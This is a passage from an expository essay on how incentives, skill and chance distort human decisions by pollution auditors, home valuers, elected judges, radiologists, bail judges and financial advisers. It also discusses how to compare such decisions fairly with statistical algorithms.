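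*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran on this system with the regulator. The regulators, auditors and factories they spoke to beforehand all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

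The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that the plant could neither shop for a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
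3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and typically ten days later. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen but not where.
4. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

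These measures support one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still report whatever the plant wants. Back-checks do little if plants keep choosing their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered just below the limit because plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, or because a weak regulator had set the limit where most plants already were, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

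The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Writing down a figure slightly below the limit costs less than taking a sample, whether the plant is clean or dirty. Because auditors gave most plants nearly the same reading, the regulator could not have used the reports to rank plants by pollution.

Across all the pollutants, 56% of back-checks in the old system were within the limits, while auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The reform reduced this false compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the reform, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the reform, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

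Factories polluted less in response to the more honest reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. This fits the regulator's focus on severe violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was less than half the limit.

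The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. They can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced most of it as a package. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump in the old system, but that comparison relies on timing rather than random assignment. They estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, and call both figures tentative. The engineering colleges might begin to collude with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

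*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a policy report by the same team (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary results from doubling government inspections from two a year to four. Plants received more citations for violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that honest audits work better than extra inspections.

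### Home valuers who know the price

An American mortgage lender needs to know what a home would sell for if the borrower stopped paying. Once the buyer and seller agree on a price, the lender orders a report from a licensed valuer (called an appraiser in the US) and tells the valuer that price. The valuer selects recent sales of similar homes, adjusts each sale price for differences such as floor area, and combines the results into one figure.

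Valuers rarely appraise a home below its contract price. This alone doesn't show that they yield to pressure, because the price is itself evidence of what the home is worth, and a valuer who has walked through the house may know things that a researcher doesn't. To test for pressure, researchers needed a valuation of the same home by someone who didn't know the price.

Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, found 8,533 cases in which two valuers assessed the same foreclosed home less than six months apart, with no alterations in between. The homes belonged to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Fannie Mae had the first valuer assess each home before putting it on the market, when there was no contract price. After a buyer had agreed to a price and applied for a mortgage, the second valuer assessed the home for the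 lender, knowing that price.

| | Price unknown | Price known |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the contract price | 44.7% | 92.7% |
| Exactly at the contract price | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Within 10% of the contract price | 60.6% | 84.3% |
| Average valuation | $155,150 | $161,547 |

The average contract price was $156,359, so the valuers who didn't know it came closer to it on average than those who did. After allowing for a small rise in local house prices between the two visits, the second valuation was 4.2% higher than the first. Also allowing for differences in how the two valuers described the home reduces the gap to 3.1%. But a valuer who wants a higher figure may describe the home more favourably, so this adjustment could remove part of the distortion.

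An honest valuer who learns the contract price should move towards it, so closer agreement is not in itself a fault. But honest valuers would move down about as readily as up. When the comparable sales pointed to a value below the contract price, the valuers who knew that price nearly always gave extra weight to the more expensive sales. When the sales pointed to a higher value, they rarely raised the figure further and seldom lowered it below the contract price. The valuers who did not know the contract price showed no such change in behaviour at that price.

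The paired reports also contain a good deal of noise. When two professionals visited the same unaltered home, they gave its construction quality the same grade only 60% of the time, and in about 9% of cases they recorded different numbers of bedrooms. Most of these disagreements would not obviously benefit anyone.

Foreclosed homes are unusual, and house prices were fairly stable between 2012 and 2015. But Eriksen and colleagues found almost the same pattern in 3.75 million home-purchase valuations from roughly the same years, 92.4% of which were at or above the contract price. They could not compare those with uninformed valuations, so the 4.2% estimate strictly applies only to the foreclosed homes.

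### Why valuers match the price

Part of the explanation is that lenders must measure a mortgage against the contract price or the valuation, whichever is lower. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200,000 and wants to borrow $160,000, or 80%. A valuation of $205,000 would leave that percentage unchanged, because the lender would use the contract price. But if the valuation is $195,000, the loan becomes 82% of the home's value, which usually means paying for mortgage insurance. The buyer must then find another $4,000 to get back to 80%, accept a costlier loan, persuade the seller to lower the price, or walk away.

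Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues (2018), in *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals*, build a model of valuers' behaviour around this rule. A low valuation may cost the lender a profitable loan, and the valuer depends on repeat business from lenders. But an inflated valuation makes the loan riskier than it looks. In the simplest version, the valuer has an honest estimate A, knows the contract price P, and reports the value V that minimizes

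b(P − V) + d(V − A)²

where b reflects the cost of endangering the sale and d the cost of overstating the value. When A is below P, the answer is V = A + b/2d, except that the valuer never goes above P. When A is above P, the valuer simply reports A.

As an invented example, suppose b/2d is $8,000 and the contract price is $200,000. A valuer who thinks the home is worth $205,000 reports that amount. One who thinks it is worth $195,000 reports $200,000, and one who thinks it is worth $185,000 reports $193,000. A reader who sees a valuation of exactly $200,000 can tell only that the valuer's own estimate was between $192,000 and $200,000. Calem and colleagues call this information loss.

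The valuer in this model serves the lender faithfully, but the buyer, who might have renegotiated the price, loses, as does anyone who later relies on the valuation to judge the loan's risk. Whether the valuer's incentives are misaligned therefore depends on whom we take to be the principal. The buyer's loss can be considerable, since a low valuation raises from 8% to 51% the chance that buyer and seller agree on a lower price, according to research that Calem and colleagues cite.

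The model predicts the most price-matching at loan sizes such as 80%, 90% and 95% of the home's value, just below the points where borrowing becomes more expensive, because a small shortfall would do the most damage there. In 1.3 million mortgage applications from 2013 to 2015, valuations came in below the contract price for 4.9% of loans at these cut-offs and 8.8% of other loans. Buyers at the cut-offs may have less cash and so bid less, which would also make low valuations rarer. Calem and colleagues tested this explanation using automated estimates and found it partly right. Among loans above 80%, low valuations were roughly half as common at the cut-offs as elsewhere, but buyers who seemed to have overpaid were only about a twentieth less common.

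*The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, directly tests the pressure from repeat business and reports a more modest result. It uses 6.5 million valuations from 2013 to 2017 and follows each step of the valuer's work. The average raw price of the comparable sales was at least the contract price in 70% of cases. Adjusting for differences between the homes raised this share to 75%, and the valuer's final weighting of the sales raised it to 92%. Valuers may have good reasons for how they choose and adjust comparable sales. The weighting is harder to defend, because accounting for which sale was nearest or most similar made almost no difference to the pattern.

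When the adjusted sales fell short of the price, valuers changed the weights enough to reach it 69% of the time. They were only about 2 percentage points more likely to do so for the loan officer they worked with most often, and about 3.5 points more likely when they were also working with their most frequent lender and estate broker. Ties to a loan officer mattered more when the gap was at least 5%, raising the likelihood of matching the price by about 18%. These comparisons include only loans that went through, so they could miss cases where a valuer refused to help and the sale collapsed.

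Most price-matching therefore happens without a close relationship. The incentive could still be a cause, because a valuer may fear losing work from any lender, even an unfamiliar one. But a valuer may also match the price to avoid arguments with an estate broker, or because knowing the price biases their judgement towards it. The evidence that valuations are biased upward is much stronger than the evidence about why.

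Regulators have tried to stop the most direct pressure on valuers. In 2007 New York's attorney general sued eAppraiseIT, a company that managed valuations for the lender Washington Mutual, for pushing its valuers to support inflated prices. A code of conduct that took effect in 2009 barred lenders from influencing valuations and separated the staff who make loans from those who order valuations. In the foreclosure study by Eriksen and colleagues, the share of valuations at or above the purchase price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, then rose to about 96% by 2015. Under the code, valuers were still told the contract price, and the rule that makes a low valuation so disruptive did not change.

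Putting a management company between lender and valuer also helps a little. In their larger study, Eriksen and colleagues found that the same valuer was about 3 percentage points less likely to raise the weights enough to match the price when such a company was involved.

### A valuer's bias against a model's noise

An automated valuation model estimates a home's value from records of past sales and of the home's features. It doesn't depend on repeat business, and in the study of 6.5 million valuations, 46% of its estimates were below the contract price, compared with 8% of the valuers' figures. But it works without an inspection, so its data may omit a new kitchen or a leaking roof. Its estimates are also much more scattered than the valuers' figures, with only 41% within 5% of the contract price, though that price is a poor standard of accuracy here because valuers were aiming for it.

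A better standard is whether borrowers later repay. Calem and colleagues applied this standard to loans from 2003 to 2009, of which 4.5% fell at least 120 days behind within three years. Automated estimates predicted these defaults somewhat better than valuers did. Valuations helped to predict default only when they were above the purchase price. The test leaves out sales that a low valuation prevented, so valuers get no credit for the worst loans they stopped.

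Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2020), in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*, reached a different result for homeowners replacing an existing mortgage. Nobody is buying the home, so there is no contract price, only the homeowner's or loan officer's estimate on the application. The rules forbid anyone to share that estimate with the valuer, but about 7.5% of valuations matched it exactly, more than coincidence or rounding could explain. The matches were concentrated among certain valuers, and loans on homes they valued defaulted slightly more often.

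But the automated model ranked the loans by risk hardly any better than the valuers did, even among loans with valuers who often matched the estimate. Among the other valuers' loans, the human figures did slightly better. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little conclude that the valuers' bias and the model's noise roughly cancel out. The algorithm's relative performance may depend on how much pressure the valuers are under, even within one profession. However, Calem and colleagues used loans from before and during the financial crisis, while Krivorotov and Lacour-Little used loans from 2013 to 2017, after the new code, so the contrast between their results may partly reflect better rules.

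How much bias and noise matter also depends on how many valuations someone relies on. Mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, combines them:

mean squared error = bias² + scatter²

A hypothetical valuer whose figures are 4% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, has a mean squared error of 16 + 25 = 41. A model with no bias and a standard deviation of 8% has a mean squared error of 64, so the valuer is the better choice for a single house.

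For a lender with 1,000 loans, overvalued and undervalued homes largely offset each other if the errors are independent, and the model's average error shrinks to about 8%/√1,000, or 0.25%. The valuers' scatter also shrinks, but their 4% bias remains, so the lender would overestimate the value of the property securing its loans by 4%.

The lender couldn't correct the valuations by deducting 4% from each one, because real valuers don't add 4% to every home. In Calem and colleagues' model, they add nothing when the honest estimate is above the price and a varying amount when it is below, so a flat deduction would undervalue some homes and leave others too high. If valuers did add 4% to every home, the deduction would let them beat the valuation model both on one house and on a thousand.

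The model's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that its errors are independent. One model values every home, and it may misjudge a whole city in the same way. If any two of its errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical size of its average error over 1,000 loans is

8% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/1,000)

With a correlation of 0.05, this is about 1.8%. With a correlation of 0.25, it is 4%, as large as the valuers' bias.

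Real models can also be biased. In the applications Calem and colleagues studied, contract prices were on average 3.9% above the automated estimates, because the model relied on past sales while prices were rising. Correcting for recent local price growth removed nearly all of the difference. In a falling market, the same delay would make the estimates too high when lenders most need accurate home values.

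Automation doesn't remove the interested parties either. A loan officer who can no longer pressure a valuer might run several models and use the highest result. If three unbiased models had independent errors with a scatter of 8%, picking the highest result would overstate values by about 6.8% on average, which is more than the invented valuer's bias. Real models share data and make similar mistakes, so the overstatement would be smaller.

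A federal rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, has addressed this danger since October 2025. It covers mortgage lenders, and firms that turn mortgages into securities, when they use these models for certain decisions about loans on a borrower's main home. These companies must have controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with anti-discrimination law. The random tests resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but the rule lets companies design their own controls, whereas outsiders chose the auditor and repeated the measurements in Gujarat.

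### Judges as elections approach

Researchers have used election dates to measure pressure from voters on judges, because nobody can send a second judge to sentence the same defendant in secret. Many American states elect their trial judges, and the law fixes these dates well in advance. If judges fear the voters, their sentences should change as an election approaches, even though the crimes are much the same.

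Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 criminal cases from the 1990s in Pennsylvania, where sitting trial judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years. They reasoned that most voters know little about a judge's work but are more likely to notice a sentence that is too short than one that is too long. In the earlier threshold formula, an approaching election increases what the judge personally stands to lose by being lenient. Sentences became longer as the vote approached. Huber and Gordon attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 additional years of imprisonment to this effect, an average of roughly 1 to 1.5 months per case.

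Washington State's trial judges serve four-year terms. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013) found in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* that these judges' sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of the electoral cycle than at the beginning. Much of the increase came from sentences above the state's guideline range, which became 50% more common over the cycle. As with the responses to medical fees, the effect was strongest where the decision-maker had the most discretion.

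Both studies can compare sentences by the same judges at different times, which is safer than comparing elected judges with appointed ones. But other people also affect sentences. Prosecutors often face elections too, and most cases end in a plea bargain, whose terms and timing depend on the lawyers. In Washington, all the trial judges are up for election in the same year, so anything else that follows a four-year cycle could produce a similar pattern. Pennsylvania's judges stand for election in different years, so that explanation is less plausible there.

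A larger problem is that these states may not be typical. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected records from ten states and found that such cycles were far from universal. One likely reason is that elections threaten some sitting judges more than others. A judge who expects no opponent has little reason to sentence differently as an election approaches. Applying Washington's 10% to elected judges in general would therefore be a mistake, and anyone evaluating a particular court would need to examine that court's records.

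When judges give longer sentences as an election approaches, the cycle is good evidence of a distortion, because two people who commit the same crime should not receive different sentences based on how close their court dates are to an election. But the cycle doesn't show whether judges are too harsh before the vote or too lenient after it. Elections are supposed to make officials do what the public wants, and the longer sentences before a vote may be closer to that. The cycle may also understate the total pressure on judges, since a judge who worries about re-election throughout the term would be harsher in every year, and a comparison between years cannot detect that.

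The election cycle also affects any comparison of judges with an algorithm. In a court like those in Washington, cases from an election year alone would make the judges look harsher than they usually are, so a fair sample has to cover the whole term.

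## Telling bad incentives from mistakes and chance

Pay, clients and voters change decisions, but a person who decides badly may have no bad incentive. A doctor who treats too many healthy people may profit from treatment, be poor at telling who is ill, or have had an unlucky month.

The cause matters because, as with the bail judge, it determines the remedy. Changing how doctors are paid can correct a bad incentive, but a well-meaning doctor who misreads X-rays will still misread them on a flat salary. A predictive model can make up for that lack of skill, but a hospital that lets the model decide must still choose a threshold for acting on its predictions. If it copies a threshold that fees have distorted, the model's decisions will be distorted too.

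### Comparing at the same treatment rate

An incentive usually moves the threshold for acting, while skill changes how cases are ranked. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Doctor A treats 200 patients, including 80 of the ill ones. Doctor B treats 400, including 95 of the ill ones. If each needless treatment counts as one unit of harm and each missed illness as four, Doctor A's decisions cause 200 units of harm and Doctor B's cause 325. A model gives every patient a risk score, so the hospital can decide how far down the list to treat.

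| | Treated | Ill, caught | Ill, missed | Healthy, treated | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 200 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 200 |
| Model | 200 | 85 | 15 | 115 | 175 |
| Doctor B | 400 | 95 | 5 | 305 | 325 |
| Model | 400 | 97 | 3 | 303 | 315 |

Only comparisons at equal treatment rates show whether the model ranks patients better than a doctor does, because treating more people catches more illness without any added skill. Treating all 1,000, for example, would catch every ill patient. At equal rates, the model catches five more ill patients than doctor A (85 against 80) and two more than doctor B (97 against 95). If the rates differ, someone selling the model could compare its 97 with A's 80 and claim that it catches 17 more, while an opponent could compare its 85 with B's 95 and claim that it misses ten more.

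The two doctors may be equally skilled, since the figures are consistent with both ranking patients identically and B treating people further down the list. B's 200 extra patients include 15 who are ill and 185 who are healthy, so B is right to treat them only if missing an illness does more than about 12 times the harm of a needless treatment. If it does four times the harm, as in the table, B treats far too many. If the doctors do rank patients identically, moving B to A's threshold would reduce the harm by 125. Replacing B with the model at B's own treatment rate would reduce it by 10. If a fee explains why B treats 400 people, changing the fee would bring most of the benefit.

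### Averages and luck

Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) warn in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* that averaging the doctors together brings the confusion back. Suppose A and B are equally skilled, and either would catch 90 ill patients by treating 300. In practice one treats fewer than 300 and the other treats more, and their average is 300 treated and 87.5 caught. A model with the same skill would catch 90 by treating 300, so it would appear to beat them. Their average is lower because each further treatment catches fewer ill patients than the last, so one doctor who treats few patients and one who treats many catch fewer in total than two who each treat 300.

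Feng and colleagues studied free check-ups for couples planning a pregnancy in 31 Chinese provinces, where doctors judged the risk of an abnormal birth. The doctors' thresholds varied widely, with some flagging nearly everyone and others hardly anyone. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the false-alarm rate averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Because of this variation, the researchers compared each doctor with the model separately.

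That makes chance a bigger problem, because the typical doctor had only about 400 cases. If 5% of those were abnormal births (an invented figure), the doctor would be judged on 20. A doctor who catches 80% in the long run would catch between 13 and 19 of the 20 about 95% of the time. Two equally good doctors could therefore have very different records.

Feng and colleagues allowed for this luck and still found strong evidence that the model outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. They then used new cases to test a system in which the model replaced those doctors and the others stayed. The share of abnormal births caught rose by 46.6%, and the false-alarm rate fell by 10.1%. The model would have replaced 51.2% of the doctors who worked only in township clinics, compared with 39.8% of those who worked only in county hospitals. This suggests differences in training or experience, although the study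 can't rule out differences in motive.

### Motives that look like mistakes

The comparison depends on each doctor applying one threshold to every patient, but incentives often make the threshold vary. A doctor might treat well-insured patients at a 5% risk and everyone else at 30%. Even if that doctor estimated every risk perfectly, the pooled record would show some lower-risk patients receiving treatment while higher-risk patients went without, which would look like a failure to rank patients by risk. Splitting the cases by whatever affects the doctor's reward, such as insurance type, would reveal the two thresholds.

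Poor ranking doesn't rule out the pay scheme as a cause either, because weak incentives can reduce effort, as they did among the Indian loan officers. The most direct check is to reward accuracy temporarily and see whether the ranking improves.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a way to separate skill from preferences using records of ordinary work. Their main sample covers about 4.7 million chest X-ray cases and 3,199 radiologists who read for emergency departments in the Veterans Health Administration. Each X-ray usually went to whoever was on call, so radiologists working at the same place and time received similar patients.

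Once a patient takes antibiotics, doctors often can't establish whether the patient had pneumonia. But a patient who goes home with untreated pneumonia tends to come back. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which researchers see outcomes only for cases decided one way. Chan and colleagues therefore counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within ten days.

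If two radiologists rank patients identically by how likely they are to have pneumonia, and one diagnoses it in 30 more patients per 1,000, that radiologist will miss either the same number of cases or up to 30 fewer. So if radiologists differed only in their threshold for diagnosis, a graph of misses against diagnoses would have a slope between −1 and 0. The actual line sloped upwards because radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more cases. Some of them must therefore have been worse at reading X-rays.

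Chan and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that the radiologists who diagnosed more had sicker patients. They checked 77 recorded characteristics of patients and X-ray orders and found only small differences. When they repeated the analysis in the 44 of 104 local hospital units where patients' ages showed no sign of uneven assignment, the upward slope was steeper.

To measure how much skill and preferences each contribute, they had to assume more about how radiologists form and act on their impressions. They estimated that the average radiologist acts as if missing a case of pneumonia were 6.7 times as bad as a false diagnosis. In the earlier threshold formula, that means diagnosing anyone whose risk is above 13%. The middle four-fifths of radiologists had thresholds between about 11% and 15%. Their accuracy varied more. The correlation between a radiologist's impression and the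 patient's true condition was 0.76 at the tenth percentile and 0.93 at the ninetieth.

Giving everyone the same skill would remove 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates. Giving everyone the same preferences would remove 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and make no significant difference to misses.

Skill affects diagnosis rates because radiologists who think a miss is much worse than a false alarm will reasonably diagnose disease when in doubt, and less skilled radiologists are in doubt more often. A high treatment rate can therefore come from honest uncertainty rather than from fees or fear of lawsuits. In the researchers' simulations, imposing one threshold on all radiologists made results worse because it reduced false alarms but caused more misses. Improving skill worked much better. Combining the impressions of two radiologists closed 35%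 of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, though this is an upper limit because it assumes their errors are independent.

This study does not show that incentives hardly matter in medicine. Chan and colleagues' term "preferences" covers outside incentives as well as personal values, and a radiologist who misjudged their own skill would produce the same pattern. Their measure of skill may also include effort, since the more accurate radiologists spent longer on their reports. More importantly, the method only explains differences between radiologists. If fear of blame made all of them treat a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm when the right figure was 3, the distortion would cause no variation. The simulations use the radiologists' own average of 6.7 as the correct social value, which rules out such a shared distortion by assumption.

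### Judges whose choices no preference can explain

Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022) provides a second method, which doesn't require estimating a judge's preferences. It tests whether any preferences within a broad class could explain the judge's decisions if the judge estimated risk accurately. If none could, the judge must be making mistakes about who is risky.

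In an invented example, a judge detains defendants of the same race and age if their estimated risk of missing court is above a single threshold. The judge releases some defendants who have missed court before, and 55% of those released miss it again. If the judge's estimates are accurate, everyone released was below the threshold, so it must be at least 55%. The judge also detains some defendants with clean records, of whom at most 45% would have missed court. Everyone detained was above the threshold, so it can't be higher than 45%. No threshold meets both conditions. Something the judge noticed in the courtroom can't explain the contradiction, because it would already have affected who was released, and so both percentages.

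In general, a judge passes if, among defendants who are alike in the traits that may affect the judge's preferences,

highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit on the failure rate in any detained group

The upper limit is necessary because nobody knows what detained people would have done. Rambachan calculates it using more lenient judges, who see similar defendants because New York City's rota assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of defendants with clean records, and 20% of the whole group are released and then miss court. Even if the remaining 10% would all have missed court, no more than 30% of the group would do so if everyone were released. The judge in the example releases 60% of the same kind of defendants, and 12% of the group are released and miss court. The 40% in jail can therefore include at most another 18% of the group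 who would have missed court, which is 45% of those detained (18/40).

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the city from November 2008 to November 2013, each with at least 5,000. Between 48% and 56% failed, depending on which traits the judge's preferences could take into account. Some judges will fail by chance when many are tested, and correcting for this lowered the range to 20% to 32%, or five to eight judges. This is a minimum, because the limits on what detained people would have done if released are loose, so a judge can make many mistakes and still pass.

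The judges who failed treated safe and risky defendants too much alike. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) analyze the same data in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and find the worst inconsistencies among the safest fifth and the riskiest fifth of defendants. When they tested only the defendants in between, every judge passed.

The test depends heavily on limiting which details of a case can affect a judge's preferences. If preferences could vary with every detail in the file, they could explain any set of decisions. Rambachan tries four versions, in which the judge's preferences may depend on none of the defendant's traits, on race alone, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge is a felony. In each version, everything else in the file may affect only the judge's estimate of risk.

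For a study of incentives, this restriction is a weakness. A judge who fears bad press may detain a defendant with a lurid old conviction even though the defendant is nearly certain to come to court. The judge has a motive, but the test would count the decision as a prediction mistake because old convictions aren't on the list. Rambachan and Ludwig partly address this by letting judges weigh missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, and at least 20% of judges still failed the test. But the embarrassment a release might cause isn't the same as the risk of violence, so some of these failures could still come from fear of blame.

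Passing the test doesn't rule out bad incentives either. The judge in the first section, who ranks defendants perfectly but detains anyone with a risk above 2.4%, would pass easily, because the test can detect misranking but not a threshold that is consistently too low.

Its advantage is that it treats judges individually. The best-known study of New York bail decisions pooled the judges, and Rambachan argues that its conclusions therefore hold only if all the judges share the same preferences and private information. Individual results also help to show where an algorithm would be useful. For the judges who failed, Rambachan estimates that a statistical rule deciding only the very safe and very risky cases would do at least as well as they did, and up to 20% better, on a deliberately cautious measure of social welfare. If the rule decided every case, it could do as much as 25% worse than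 the judges, depending on how much harm one assigns to needless detention. These estimates describe the courts before New York changed its bail law in 2019.

### Large rewards for hard problems

In an experiment, researchers can set the rewards and don't have to guess at anyone's preferences, but participants still have to know what the rewards are. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) uses the example of booking a flight that might be late. Under the paper's scores for each outcome, the best policy is to book unless the chance of delay is above about 36%. Someone who didn't know the scores might reasonably book at 45% and would look biased. Hullman and colleagues also reviewed 46 recent studies of people making decisions with help from AI. Thirty-nine concluded that people decided badly, but only 10 of those 39 gave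 even one group of participants enough information to work out the right decision.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether people reason better when the stakes are high, using problems with objectively correct answers. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large prizes. Some students could win about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, which was more than the typical participant's monthly income.

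One of the problems closely resembles what doctors and bail judges do. One per cent of women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. What is the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer? The answer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

Most people give a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is. The other problems tested whether an irrelevant number would sway students' estimates, whether they could identify the evidence that would disprove a rule, and whether they would resist a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind.

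The larger prize made students spend about 40% longer on each question, so they evidently noticed it and tried harder, but their answers hardly improved. The only statistically significant gain was on questions with a tempting wrong answer, where the share of correct responses rose from 38% to about 48%. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% across tasks. Sixty-eight researchers and students with training in experimental economics had predicted much larger gains, averaging about 25% from the standard prize to the large one.

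These results seem to conflict with those from the Indian loan officers, who improved under better pay. The results probably differ because the loan officers could improve by reading more of the file, whereas a student who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result can't discover the method by trying harder. Better incentives should therefore help most when people neglect information they know how to use. A statistical model helps more when they have the information but combine it badly.

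The experiment is limited as evidence about professionals. The students answered a few unfamiliar questions within about an hour, whereas a hospital or bank with strong reasons to be accurate could train its staff, buy software or hire different people. Enke and colleagues also tested only larger rewards for being right, so their results provide little evidence about what would happen if someone removed a reward for being wrong, such as a bonus for bad loans.

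### Advisers who take their own advice

Misaligned incentives seem to explain expensive financial advice. Advisers on commission earn more when clients buy costly funds and trade often, and many clients do both. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) checked this explanation by looking at how Canadian advisers invested their own money. The data covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large firms between 1999 and 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, a summary of an earlier draft.

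The advisers typically invested their own money the way they told their clients to. They traded frequently, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive managed funds and held too few kinds of investment. Their net returns were about −3% a year, similar to their clients'. They kept investing this way after they had left the industry and had no clients to persuade, which suggests they hadn't held poor portfolios just to seem sincere.

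In the childbirth study, by contrast, mothers who were doctors had fewer caesareans than other mothers. The two cases show why it is useful to examine what experts choose for themselves. If experts choose differently from the people they advise, they probably know better than their advice suggests, but if they make the same poor choices, mistaken beliefs are the more likely cause.

Incentives still played some part in the advice. In *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the study, Linnainmaa and colleagues report that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. But differences in belief accounted for most of the variation in what advisers earned. Sincere beliefs also don't prove that the commission system is harmless, because firms that depend on commissions may prefer to hire and train people who believe in expensive funds. Banning commissions would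 stop some self-serving trades in the short run, but many existing advisers would probably keep recommending the funds they had bought for themselves. Over time, a ban might change who enters the profession.

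## Choosing what to compare the algorithm with

A ban on commissions and a program that picks funds are two remedies for the same poor financial advice. A researcher could show that the program does better than today's advisers and still recommend the wrong remedy, having never considered the ban. The result depends on the comparator, meaning the decision process against which someone judges the algorithm. There are four main candidates:

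- **Humans as they now work.** This comparison shows whether adopting the algorithm would be better than leaving everything alone.
- **Humans under better incentives** that someone could realistically introduce. This shows whether the algorithm is the best remedy available.
- **An ideal decision**, the best that anyone could make with the information available and the public's own view of how bad each error is. This shows how much avoidable harm would remain.
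- **Another algorithm.** This shows whether the buyer has picked the right product.

### Four answers about one algorithm

In an invented example, an office decides 1,000 benefit claims a month, and its officers' mistakes cost the public 100 units. If the officers' pay were reformed, their mistakes would cost 70, and the new pay scheme would cost another 10 to run. An algorithm's mistakes would cost 75, and the algorithm would cost 5 to run. The table also includes a points score that a clerk can work out by hand, and an ideal decision-maker, who still makes some mistakes because the files don't contain everything.

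| | Harm from mistakes | Added running cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present officers | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Officers under reformed pay | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Algorithm | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Points score | 78 | 1 | 79 |
| Ideal decision | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The algorithm saves 20 units compared with the present officers, but saves nothing compared with the same officers under reformed pay. It costs 1 unit more than the points score. Its mistakes do 30 units more harm than an ideal decision-maker's, while the present officers' mistakes do 55 units more. All of these comparisons are true, so a seller will quote the 20-unit saving and an opponent will quote the gap from the ideal.

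The most important comparator depends on what the decision-maker can change. A manager who can buy software but can't alter civil-service pay should compare the algorithm with the present officers and the points score. A legislature that can also change pay should include the pay reform in the comparison.

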